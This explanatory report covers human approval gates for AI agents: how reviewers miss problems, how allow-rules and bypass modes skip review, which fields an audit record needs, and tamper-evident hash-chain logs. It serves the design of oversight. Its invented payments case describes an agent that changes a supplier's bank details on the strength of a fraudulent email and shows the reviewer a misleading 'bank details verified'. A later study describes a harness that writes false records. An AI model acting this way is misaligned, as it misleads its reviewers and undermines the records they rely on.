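# Human approval of AI agent actions: keeping records that can be reconstructed and measuring whether review still works

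## What is a gated decision, and how can human review fail?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans and carries out a task over several steps, acting on other computer systems. There is no generally accepted definition, but the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes most agents as having some independence in planning, deciding and acting towards a goal that a user has set. While a chatbot can draft a letter to a supplier, an agent can also send it, change the supplier's bank details in a database and pay the invoice. Some of these actions are difficult or impossible to reverse, so many organisations let an agent prepare them but require a person's approval before they happen, an arrangement known as having a "human in the loop". The approval should stop bad actions and leave a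 record of who allowed the others.

### One request, step by step

The language model inside an agent only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool (a function developers have connected to the model, such as "send payment") and fills in details such as the payee, account number and amount. Ordinary software then reads the call and runs it. Developers can add a gate before the call runs, a point where the agent must stop until a human reviewer approves, edits or rejects the proposed action. The reviewer may be the agent's user or a separate employee.

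In an invented example, a company uses an agent to pay suppliers. The agent matches a $4,800 invoice to a purchase order, and the model writes a call to the payment tool. If the company built the agent with the toolkit from LangChain, a firm that makes software for agent developers, the toolkit checks the call against a policy that lists which tools need approval. The payment tool is on the list, so the toolkit halts the agent and saves its state, which lets the agent resume later from the same point. A reviewer then approves, edits or rejects the call. If the reviewer approves it, the payment runs exactly as the model wrote it. If the reviewer edits it, for instance by changing the account number, the edited payment runs. If the reviewer rejects it, nothing runs, and the reviewer's reason goes back to the model, which continues from there and may propose something else. LangChain advises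 reviewers to keep edits small, because after a large edit the model may re-evaluate its approach and run the tool more than once, which could pay the supplier twice.

A gated decision is one complete pass through a gate. It consists of the proposed action, what the reviewer saw, the reviewer's answer and what happened next. A single task or screen can produce many gated decisions. For example, LangChain by default groups all the calls from one model turn that need approval into one pause, but the reviewer must still answer each call separately.

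What the reviewer saw belongs in that definition because people judge what is displayed, and the display can leave out most of the action. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, shows a typical prompt with the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and a question asking whether to proceed. What `npm test` does depends on a project configuration file that isn't on the screen, so anyone who approves the command is trusting that file. AWS's design guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, warns that review becomes a formality when reviewers get only the proposed action, without the agent's reasoning, its data sources or the possible consequences. IMDA warns of the opposite mistake, giving reviewers long logs and raw data that they cannot digest. A payments reviewer probably needs little more than the payment, the invoice and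 the purchase order, shown together.

### Ways past the prompt

Whether an action is gated at all depends on the product and its settings. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, states that there "SHOULD always" be a human able to deny a tool call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, and the protocol lets developers choose the form of user interaction.

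Users can also remove gates themselves. The Claude Code prompt offers four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for commands of this form; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. "Don't ask again" creates a standing allow-rule. For a shell command (an instruction typed to the operating system), Claude Code saves the rule to a file and applies it in every later session in that project, so one click can approve any number of future actions. AWS calls such a rule a persistent trust grant. According to its guidance, the reviewer then exercises judgment when the rule is made, not when the action is taken. AWS advises limiting each grant to a specific command or resource and avoiding wildcard grants entirely, because they remove human oversight from a whole class of operations.

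Some modes switch off many prompts at once. In Claude Code's acceptEdits mode, the agent can edit, move and delete files in its working directory without asking, and bypassPermissions mode skips nearly every prompt. Codex, the coding agent described in OpenAI's *Sandbox*, has an approval policy named "never". Codex normally runs inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach, but "full access" combines the "never" policy with no sandbox.

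Users can also have an automated check review an agent's actions. This is software, often a second AI model, that allows or blocks an action in place of a person or before a person reviews it. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and Anthropic says that in recent versions, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. In Codex, a person is the default reviewer, but users can send eligible prompts to a reviewer agent.

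Many users take these exits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, before the default changed, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Most of those rules were very broad. Some permitted any command, and many more permitted anything run through a programming language such as Python, which in practice is almost as permissive. The company also reports that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Anthropic published these numbers to argue for replacing prompts with its own automated check, and they cover programmers using one product, so they are weak evidence about a finance department where an administrator controls the settings. But they show that a gate's log may cover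 only part of what an agent does. An action allowed by a standing rule produces no gated decision, so any rate calculated from the log describes only the requests that still reach the gate.

### Catches, misses and false alarms

A request that reaches the gate is either acceptable or not, and the reviewer either approves it or stops it. A request is acceptable if a competent reviewer with the relevant documents and enough time would have approved it. Later events do not change this, so a deposit paid to a supplier that unexpectedly goes bankrupt the next day was still acceptable.

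| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Request is acceptable** | Correct approval | False alarm |
| **Request should be stopped** | Miss | Catch |

An edit counts as a stop if it removes what was wrong with the request. If a reviewer tidies the payment reference but leaves a fraudulent account number in place, that counts as a miss.

The table gives the rates that matter for judging review:

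- Catch rate = catches ÷ (catches + misses), the share of requests that should have been stopped that the reviewer did stop.
- False alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct approvals), the share of acceptable requests that the reviewer stopped.
- Approval rate = (correct approvals + misses) ÷ all gated requests.

The approval rate is the easiest measure to obtain and the hardest to interpret. It is 100% both for a reviewer who approves everything without reading and for a meticulous reviewer whose agent made no mistakes that week. The first reviewer's catch rate is zero if the agent made any mistakes, while the second has no catch rate because there were no mistakes to catch.

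The invented company's payments agent raises 1,000 gated requests a week. Its reviewers approve 970 and reject 30, similar to the 97% of permission prompts that Anthropic reports users approve in Claude Code. These two numbers come directly from the log and are the column totals in the table. The log does not show how many of the 970 were misses or how many of the 30 were false alarms, because reviewers don't label their decisions as mistakes when they make them. Some misses are discovered later, when a supplier complains or an auditor finds a duplicate payment, but others never are.

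### A perfect log can record worthless approvals

Suppose one of the 970 turns out, eight months later, to have sent money to a fraudster. An investigator will want to know what the agent proposed, what was on the reviewer's screen, who answered and when, and whether the payment that left the bank was the one the reviewer approved. Good records can show all of this. The company's managers worry instead about whether their reviewers would stop the next such request. That depends on the catch rate across many decisions, which can't be found from the record of a single decision, however detailed.

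An answer to the investigator's question does not necessarily answer the managers'. AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation, and describes the result as "an auditable record of human oversight". Each of those fields can be accurate even if the reviewer approves every request without examining it, which this report calls reflexive approval. The record would show who approved each request and when, but not whether they examined it.

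At the extreme, an approval gate can operate with no human review at all. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested whether coding assistants look at signs of trustworthiness before they install software. Half of its trials had an approval gate, and in 951 of those 960 trials a script standing in for the user granted a total of 4,498 requests. This was a sensible shortcut for the experiment, but a log of those trials could contain a complete and accurate record of every request, approval and resulting action even though no person had looked at any of them.

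Having people write the record themselves does not guarantee attention either. Bainbridge (1983) observed in *Ironies of Automation* that a classic way to keep industrial plant operators attentive to a steady process was to make them keep a log, but that people can write down numbers "without noticing what they are". Conversely, a company can have careful reviewers who catch many problems but leave no record from which anyone could later work out their reasons.

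### Why reviewers stop looking

Automation bias is the habit of using a system's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information yourself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a false invoice because the agent proposed paying it.

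Complacency is usually defined as a person monitoring an automated system less often than the task requires, with performance suffering as a result (*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*). Highly reliable systems make it more likely. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it arises when other work competes with the automated task for the operator's attention. Users of AI agents are almost always in that position because, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they are trying to do their own job while judging the accuracy and safety of each step the agent takes.

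Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) found that users' adherence to permission warnings fell substantially over three weeks. Software companies often call this "approval fatigue", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. The word "fatigue" can mislead, because the standard scientific definition of habituation, quoted in *Habituation to pain*, excludes sensory and motor fatigue. A reviewer who is rested and distrusts the agent can still click through its prompts.

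Bainbridge argued that, aside from lapses of attention, automating a task takes away the practice that makes a supervisor competent to step in. Writing about process plants and aircraft, Bainbridge noted that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. But manual skills and the ability to recall knowledge of the process both deteriorate without use. Taking over also requires knowing what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, while an operator called in by an alarm has to act with very little information. And alarms tend to come when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill to handle than normal operation.

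A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge concluded that when a computer decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its rules in real time and can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short theoretical paper that draws on other people's studies, and not all of it applies to an approval gate. Bainbridge relied on vigilance research showing that people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Reviewers at a gate don't have to watch in that way, because each case is sent to them and held until they answer. The point about skill applies better, and Mitchell and colleagues extend it to AI agents, though they call the evidence for agents "emerging".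 At the payments company, the first reviewers will be clerks who spent years matching invoices to orders by hand and can recognize a doctored invoice. Bainbridge raised the same worry in 1983 about plants, whose systems were then "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

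## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed later?

At the invented payments company, a clerk approves the $4,800 invoice in March. In November the supplier, Harlow Packaging, reports it unpaid, and the company learns that the money went to a fraudster. The bank statement shows that $4,800 left the account on 3 March, but not who allowed it or why. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes this as typical of traditional logs, which record an event such as "payment executed" without clearly linking it to what anyone wanted or approved.

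### From the investigator's questions to the fields

Each question that an investigator will ask in November calls for certain fields, and the software has to store them in March.

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| What did the agent propose? | The exact tool call with all its arguments; the task it belonged to; the versions of the model, the agent software and its instructions |
| Under which policy? | The policy's version and the rule that sent the request to a person |
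| What did the reviewer see? | The text or screen as displayed; the documents on offer, and which of them the reviewer opened |
| Who answered, and with what authority? | The reviewer's identity, role and approval limit on that day |
| How did the reviewer answer? | The times of display, opening and answer; the answer itself; any edits; the reason |
| What happened next? | The call that actually ran, its result, and later events such as a complaint or a refund |

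*EP Architecture* (2026), a proposal for approving agent actions across organisations, has a similar list of facts that an auditor, insurer or regulator may need months later, including identity, delegation, policy, approval, invocation and outcome. The list does not include what the approver saw.

Documents need to be stored as copies, because a supplier's linked file may have changed by the time someone reconstructs the decision. The proposed call and the executed call need separate entries even when they are identical, because a reviewer can edit a call and software can fail between the reviewer's answer and the call's execution.

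### One payment, in full

A complete record of the Harlow payment could look like this (all times are on 3 March 2026 unless another date appears):

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | No. 20931, from the task "process invoice 2217" |
| Agent | Payments agent 2.8.1, instructions version 31, model P-4 (January build) |
| Proposed call | Send payment: payee Harlow Packaging, account ending 3391 (full number stored), $4,800.00, reference "INV 2217" |
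| Policy | Payments policy version 14, rule 3: a payment above $1,000 needs approval from one payables clerk |
| On the screen | "Pay Harlow Packaging $4,800.00 to the account on file. Invoice matches purchase order. Bank details verified." |
| Documents on offer | Invoice 2217, purchase order 881, supplier file (copies stored) |
| Documents opened | Invoice 2217, at 10:47:16 |
| Reviewer | Clerk C-07, payables clerk, approval limit $5,000 |
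| Times | Displayed in the clerk's queue 09:14:06; opened 10:47:12; answered 10:47:31 |
| Answer | Approved, no edits, no reason given |
| Executed call | Sent 10:47:33, identical to the proposed call |
| Result | Transfer accepted by the bank, reference 77-10482 |
| Later events | 4 November: supplier reports the invoice unpaid. 6 November: bank confirms that the account is not Harlow's |

The investigator starts with the account number in the proposed call. Harlow's earlier payments went to an account ending 7702, and the stored copy of invoice 2217 also gives 7702. So the invoice was genuine and the bank details in the call were fraudulent. The policy entry records why the request was sent to a person, and the reviewer entry shows that the amount was within the clerk's limit.

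The times show that the request waited 93 minutes and that the clerk then had it open for 19 seconds, with the invoice open for the last 15. The active review time, meaning the time a reviewer spends examining a request, was at most 19 seconds, because the clerk may have looked away for part of it.

The clerk could see the correct account number on the invoice, but the screen showed no number to compare it with. It showed only "the account on file" and a statement that the details were verified. To find the mismatch, the clerk would also have had to open the supplier file. The approval still counts as a miss, but the screen's design was a large part of the cause. In the last two steps, the executed call matches the proposed one, so the payment did not change on its way to the bank, and the bank's confirmation in November shows where the money went.

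### The same record with a field missing

If the company had stored everything except the text on the screen, the investigator would see a proposed call with an account ending 3391, an open invoice with an account ending 7702, and a clerk who approved the payment anyway. The investigator would probably conclude, wrongly, that the clerk had both numbers in view and overlooked the difference, and nothing in the record would reveal the mistake. Even if the clerk remembered the screen, that memory would be weak evidence after eight months and perhaps several thousand other approvals.

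The record must also include the version of the policy in force when the clerk made the decision. In May the company adopted version 15 of its policy, which tells clerks to phone the supplier if the bank details have changed in the past 30 days. Version 14, which applied at the time of the decision, had no such rule. An investigator who has only the current policy will conclude that the clerk skipped a mandatory call. Without the version number, nobody can tell whether the clerk broke the rules or followed rules that were too weak, and the company would respond to those two cases very differently.

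*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives an example of a broken trail: a trace that records the tool calls but not the version of the policy that allowed them. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers, for the parts that make an action accountable. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 documents, but the placement of checkpoints, where a person or a rule can stop the agent, was clearly visible in only 6. The counts are weak evidence of how common good records are in practice, because they chose documents rich in technical detail and companies may have controls that they don't publish. The counts suggest that developers write more about what agents do than about how they can be stopped.

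### Why running the model again is no substitute

Giving the agent the same invoice again when a dispute arises can't replace stored records, because the result may differ from what happened in March. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the result can vary even if nothing has changed. The model's provider may also have updated or withdrawn the model, and the company will have corrected Harlow's bank details, so the agent would now propose paying the right account.

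Even an exact repeat of the agent's run would reproduce only its proposal, not what was on the clerk's screen, which documents the clerk opened, or what the bank received.

If the company kept the original inputs, it can re-run the agent on them a hundred times and count how often the agent proposes the fraudulent account. That measures a tendency, which helps engineers fix the agent, but it can't establish what happened on 3 March. *ANASSA* (Papantoniou and Hilton, 2026), a design for agents that work with geographic data, would keep versions, parameters and evidence identifiers so that a run can be repeated. It also requires that people can reconstruct a finished run from its records "without relying on hidden model reasoning".

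### The agent's reasons are a claim to check

The clerk's screen displayed "Bank details verified," which the agent had written. The investigator can compare this message with the log of the agent's actions. The log contains one relevant action, a lookup in the supplier file at 09:13:58, which returned the account ending 3391. The agent did not compare that number with the invoice or earlier payments, so "verified" meant only that the payment matched the company's own supplier file.

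Shi and DiFranzo warn that the system that acted may also produce the explanation, the validation and the confidence statement that people then use to justify the action. A language model can write a plausible reason even if that reason played no part in its choice. Asking the agent in November why it proposed the payment is even worse, because it would have to compose an answer from whatever records someone gave it.

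The company should still store the reason the agent gave in March as part of what the reviewer saw, because the clerk read it and may have relied on it. The system that received the agent's request is a better source for what the agent did. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want each tool or service to log the request as it arrived, "not as reported by the Agent". In the Harlow case, that means the logs of the payment system and the supplier database.

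### Actions that no person saw

The record of the gated decision doesn't show how the wrong account got into the supplier file, because that change happened a day earlier and didn't go through a gate. On 2 March the agent read an email that appeared to come from Harlow and announced new bank details. It updated the supplier file at once because a standing allow-rule covered edits to that database. If the company logs only gated decisions, the investigator can't trace the wrong account back to the email.

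An action that runs without human approval needs the same log entries for the call, the versions and the result as a reviewed action. Instead of a reviewer's answer, the log should record why none was required, such as an allow-rule, a mode that skips prompts, or approval by an automated check. For an allow-rule, the log should also show its wording, who created it and when.

These entries matter for measurement too. Human review can stop a harmful action only if the action reaches the gate and the reviewer then catches it:

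Share of harmful actions stopped by reviewers = share that reaches the gate × catch rate

If half of all harmful actions go through the approval gate and reviewers catch 80% of those, review stops 40% of all harmful actions. If only a tenth go through the gate, the same reviewers stop 8%. A company that logs only gated decisions can't tell from that log which case it is in. A full action log gives it a list of ungated actions to sample from, though someone still has to work out which of them were harmful. Counting harmful actions is only a start, because they differ in how much damage they do. A single change to a supplier's bank details, for example, can redirect every later payment to that supplier.

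Coding agents already log some of this. Claude Code logs an event for each permission decision, recording the tool, the decision (accept or reject) and its source. Anthropic lists six sources: a configuration setting, a hook (a script that runs automatically at that point), and a user's temporary permission, permanent permission, rejection or abort. According to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex logs a similar event with "config" or "user" as the source. In March 2026, a change to the Codex code gave approvals by the reviewer agent their own source label (gabec-openai, 2026, *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly*). Anyone who later computes an approval rate needs this distinction, because approvals by software would otherwise be counted as human ones.

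Vaughan reports that Codex records the approval policy and sandbox mode once, at the start of a session. To learn which policy applied to a particular command, an investigator has to find the session's first event, and any policy change during the session needs its own entry.

OpenAI's security team uses these logs when a security tool on a computer flags unusual behaviour by Codex. *Running Codex safely* describes an AI triage agent that inspects the original request, tool activity, approval decisions, results and any network blocks. The agent passes its analysis to the security team, who judge whether the behaviour was expected, an honest mistake or something worse.

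### Proposed standards for audit records

No common format yet covers all the fields that the Harlow investigation needed. Several people have proposed common formats through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) is the most detailed proposal. It requires every record to state the time, the agent and its version, the session, the type of action, the outcome, and whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. Sharif added this last requirement in August, arguing that a log written afterwards cannot prove that any check took place beforehand. For payments by systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the proposal requires two linked records, one for the authorisation and one for the result.

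The draft covers human approval in much less detail. An optional field covers cases where a person "intervened in or overrode" the agent's action, and holds an identifier for the person, a reason and the action the agent would otherwise have taken. This field suits an edit or an override, but there is no obvious place to record a plain "yes", by far the most common answer at a gate. The draft also lists nine standard reasons for denying an action, from insufficient permissions to a sanctions match. Refusal by a reviewer isn't one of them, though developers can add their own codes.

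A reader of Sharif's sample trail could easily mistake an automated decision for human approval. The trail follows a £500 transfer, and the record that authorises the payment has the decision type "approve". The agent's software made that decision 15 milliseconds after the result of a sanctions check arrived, and no person took part at any point.

Schrock (2026), in *Binding Named-Human Authorization Evidence into Agent-Action Records*, found the same gap in eleven proposals and related documents, including Sharif's. Each reserves a place for human authorisation without defining what belongs there. Under the rules Schrock proposes, a field that merely asserts that a human approved does not count as evidence. The record must contain an approval that a reader can verify and that matches the exact action, so that nobody can attach the clerk's approval of one payment to another. A refusal should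 be recorded as its own event. A missing approval proves nothing unless someone signs a statement that they searched specified sources at a specified time and found none.

Companies that already monitor their software are more likely to use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity. Its conventions for generative AI include a "span", a record of one operation from start to end, for each tool an agent runs. The table compares that span with the two proposals. Several cells mention a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from data. A hash can confirm that a text is the original, but the text can't be recovered from it.

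| Field | Sharif | Schrock | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact arguments | Hash only | Hash of the action | Optional, off by default |
| What the reviewer saw | Optional hash of the context sent to the person | No field | No field |
| Reviewer | Optional pseudonym or role | Named person, signature, optional role | No field |
| Unchanged approval | No field of its own | Signed approval | No field |
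| Edit | Optional: the original action | No field; approval must match the final action | No field |
| Refusal | Outcome "denied" | Signed denial | No field |
| Policy | Optional reference | Optional identifier | No field |
| Times of opening and answer | One time per record | No field of their own | Start and end of the tool run only |
| Result | Required | Left to the record that carries the approval | Error type; full result optional |

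The row on what the reviewer saw is the weakest. Sharif comes closest, but a hash of the context would have helped the Harlow investigation only if the company had also kept the text elsewhere.

The many gaps listed under OpenTelemetry reflect its purpose. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader* argues that the spec was written for a developer looking for bugs, who needs to know what ran, whereas an auditor needs to know who permitted it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists eight standard operations, such as chatting, retrieving documents and executing a tool, but approval is not among them. In January 2026 a GitHub user, slovingu8688-beep, proposed adding an event for an action that a system evaluated and deliberately did not execute. Without such an event, a payment that the clerk rejects leaves no tool span, because the tool never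 ran. Developers can add their own fields, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done for their coding agents, but then each product's fields have to be interpreted separately.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose an architecture rather than a single format. Users' software, agents and services would each write their own records, linked by a shared identifier. Approvals and refusals would go into "interaction records", the resulting actions into "action records", and changes in what the agent may do into "authorization transition records", which would include the allow-rule that let the agent edit supplier files. They also want to record the rarer cases in which an action should have gone to a person but didn't.

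Two other proposals specify some of the necessary records. *Verifiable ACRs* (Birkholz, 2026) defines entries for messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning and events, but no entry type specific to approval. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) specifies a record of each session and a package for regulators, and ties both to a mechanism for escalating to a person. A companion draft by Sato pairs an entry before each action with one after it, including denials.

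None of this is a finished standard. All the IETF documents are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit and which lapse after six months unless the author renews them. Sharif's August version runs until 19 February 2027, *EP Architecture* until 22 January, and Schrock's draft, which is intended only to be informational, until 4 January. The May versions by Kuehlewind and Birkholz and by Sato expired in November 2026, and Birkholz's February version expired in August. The IETF's page for the earlier version of Sharif's draft listed no responsible area director, the official who would oversee its progress towards publication. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are in use but still labelled "Development". The project has moved them to a separate repository but, according to TrueFoundry's *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*, had made no official release from it by 21 August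 2026. A company that builds a gate now would do best to store the fields it needs in its own format and convert them later.

### How much to keep

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research that regulators and standards bodies are converging on audit trails complete enough to reconstruct an agent's chain of decisions. But technical defaults limit what is recorded. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing inputs and outputs unless the user opts in, and Sharif forbids raw content in audit records altogether. Their reasons are storage, privacy and security.

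Saving storage is the weakest reason to record less at a gate like the one at the payments company. Sharif estimates that a record with optional fields takes up 800 to 2,000 bytes, so an agent that produces 10,000 records a day would fill at most about 7 gigabytes a year. Copies of documents take more room, but if each of the company's 1,000 weekly requests came with a megabyte of screen text and invoices, a year's worth would be 52 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A coding agent that reads large files all day would need more storage. Many monitoring systems save space by keeping only a sample of their data. That works for measuring speed, but a sampled log will probably lack the payment someone later asks about.

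Privacy is a more serious objection. Screens and invoices contain names, bank details and sometimes health or salary data, and Bengio and colleagues report that Google's framework treats logs as a target for attackers for this reason. Sharif and OpenTelemetry suggest much the same remedy, which is to keep the content in a separate store with tighter access and put only a reference in the log. Hashing alone protects the data less than it seems to, because some values are easy to guess. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, so someone who knows the rest of a payment can hash every candidate on a laptop until one matches.

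Separate storage also lets a company delete content earlier than the log, but this limits what anyone can reconstruct afterwards. If the company had erased its screen texts after six months, the Harlow investigation would have begun in November with the misleading version of the record, in which the clerk seems to have ignored two different account numbers. Laws set some retention periods, and within them it makes sense to keep what the reviewer saw for at least as long as errors of that kind usually take to surface.

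A log of when clerk C-07 opened each request, which documents the clerk read and how long the answer took is also a detailed record of the clerk's working day. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues, who found that record-keeping for accountability can change how an organisation works, raise fears of surveillance and provoke resistance. Recording reading times could also make them unreliable, because clerks who believe that their manager ranks them by reading time can leave an invoice open for a minute without looking at it.

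Sharif recommends identifying the reviewer by a pseudonym or a role. A role alone is not enough, because an investigator has to check the reviewer's authority and may want to ask what they remember. A pseudonym works if someone outside the reviewer's line of management holds the list of names and opens it only for an investigation. The company can also limit the log to events at the approval step. The Harlow reconstruction required a record of when the clerk opened the invoice, but not keystrokes, mouse movements or camera footage.

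## How can a later reader check the record and know that the decision was obeyed?

In November, the Harlow investigator relies on a record that the company wrote about itself in March. Some people at the company might have a reason to change it. For example, the engineers who designed the approval screen would look better if it had shown both account numbers, and an engineer with database access could change that entry in seconds. The software could also have left something out of the record. Even if the clerk's "approved" or "rejected" is genuine, the payment system may not have acted on it.

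### Detecting changes with a chain of hashes

A hash can confirm that a text is unchanged. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one character of the text gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

Hashing each entry separately isn't enough, because someone could delete an entry together with its hash. A hash chain ties the entries together:

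h(i) = H(h(i−1), i, entry i)

Here H is the hash function, i is the entry's position in the log, h(i−1) is the hash of the entry before it, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses this formula for the log of a gateway that decides whether an agent's tool calls may run. A checking program recomputes the chain from the start and reports the first break.

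The table shows the chain applied to four entries from the Harlow record, with made-up four-character hashes. In the two altered versions, an engineer has replaced the text on the screen with "Pay account ending 3391. Invoice shows account ending 7702", which would shift the blame to the clerk.

| i | Entry | Original hash | Engineer replaces entry 2 and its hash | Engineer rewrites the chain from entry 2 |
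|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposed call: $4,800.00 to account ending 3391 | 8f21 | 8f21 | 8f21 |
| 2 | Text on the screen | c07a | 2b96 | 2b96 |
| 3 | Answer: clerk C-07 approved | 51de | 51de | a4f0 |
| 4 | Executed call: same as proposed | e394 | e394 | 70bd |

If the engineer changes only the text, the check fails at entry 2, because the new text gives a hash of 2b96 and the log still holds c07a. If the engineer also replaces that hash, the check fails at entry 3, where H(2b96, 3, entry 3) is a4f0 but the log holds 51de. But if the engineer recomputes every hash to the end, the resulting chain, shown in the last column, passes the check. Anyone who can write to the whole log can do this, because the hash function is public and needs no secret key.

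Cutting off the end of the log is even easier. If the engineer deletes entry 4, the first three entries still form a valid chain.

### Keeping the latest hash somewhere else

Both tricks fail if someone outside the engineer's control has a copy of the latest hash from before the change. Suppose the company emailed "four entries, e394" to its outside auditor on the evening of 3 March. In November the auditor recomputes the chain, gets 70bd instead of e394, and knows that somebody has changed the log. The auditor can't recover the original entries from the hash, so the company also needs a backup.

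Kodathala warns that the gateway's operator has to copy the latest hash regularly to outside storage that doesn't allow changes, because the gateway can't do this by itself. Anything written since the last copy can still be rewritten. With nightly copies, an engineer who notices the mistake on the afternoon of 3 March has until that evening to rewrite the record, but one who hears about the fraud in November is eight months too late.

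Somebody also has to check the copies. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach considered how outsiders could catch a log keeper they don't trust at all. A keeper who knows nobody will check a particular hash can tamper freely with the entries it covers. The keeper can also show the auditor a history that ends in e394 and the investigator one that ends in 70bd. Each history is valid on its own, so the auditor and the investigator will discover the fraud only if they compare hashes.

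A transparency log makes such comparisons routine. It is an append-only log, often run by a separate organisation, that publishes its latest hash and can prove what it contains. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains the usual design, a Merkle tree, using an example with four records. The log hashes each record, hashes the results in pairs, then hashes the two pair hashes into a single "tree head". To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator supplies that record, the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. A checker can compute the tree head from these and compare it with the published one.

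Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to such a proof. Crosby and Wallach estimated that proving one event is among 80 million might take 800 megabytes with a simple chain, while their tree-based prototype needed 3 kilobytes. A similarly short proof can show that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

The best-known transparency logs hold the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Under IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a log can issue a signed timestamp for a certificate. If the log's operator can't later prove that the log contains the certificate, the timestamp is evidence that the log was not run correctly. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2025), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, describe a more general service for signed statements. The IETF has published their document as RFC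 9943, while the documents on agent records are still drafts.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz would use this kind of service for agent records. Once the log has issued a receipt for a record, nobody can plausibly deny that the record existed with that content at that time. A payments company could register only the hashes of its invoices, so it wouldn't have to publish the invoices themselves. An append-only log that the company runs itself gives weaker protection. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, it may reveal tampering, but readers still have to trust the operator.

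### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

A company whose log exposes every deletion may also have a duty to delete personal data. One way to do both, called crypto-erasure, is to encrypt each person's data with a separate key and compute the hash chain over the encrypted text. Destroying the key makes the data unreadable, even in backups, but leaves the encrypted text in place, so the hashes still match. This works only if the company destroys every copy of the key.

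Kodathala uses the same name for a different method. The gateway encrypts messages and tool arguments. Its chain covers a hash of the content and the decision but not the encrypted text, so the chain still verifies after the software clears that text. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted text, marks the row as redacted and adds a redaction entry to the chain. The keys can stay because nothing is left to decrypt.

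If the company had used either method on its screen texts before November, the investigator could still have confirmed that clerk C-07 approved request 20931 at 10:47:31, but could not have read what the screen displayed. With the gateway's method, the investigator could have checked any copy of the text found elsewhere against the remaining hash. Hashing the content together with a long random value, and later deleting both, prevents anyone from guessing an account number from its hash.

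### Entries that nobody wrote

These checks cover only the entries that were recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that chains an agent's log and anchors it on a blockchain, and it states that completeness is not a goal. The system protects events that reach the recorder but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it.

The software that runs an agent, often called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave one coding harness a hash chain over its own record and then made it write false records in 28 runs. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence that the model never produced in the other 14. The chain verified all 28 times because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

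Records can also have gaps when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, Dai and colleagues found that tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified software.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second source. In one study, researchers altered one place in each of 115 records and showed every copy, altered or untouched, to three volunteers. By majority vote, the volunteers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also wrongly flagged 42% of the untouched ones.

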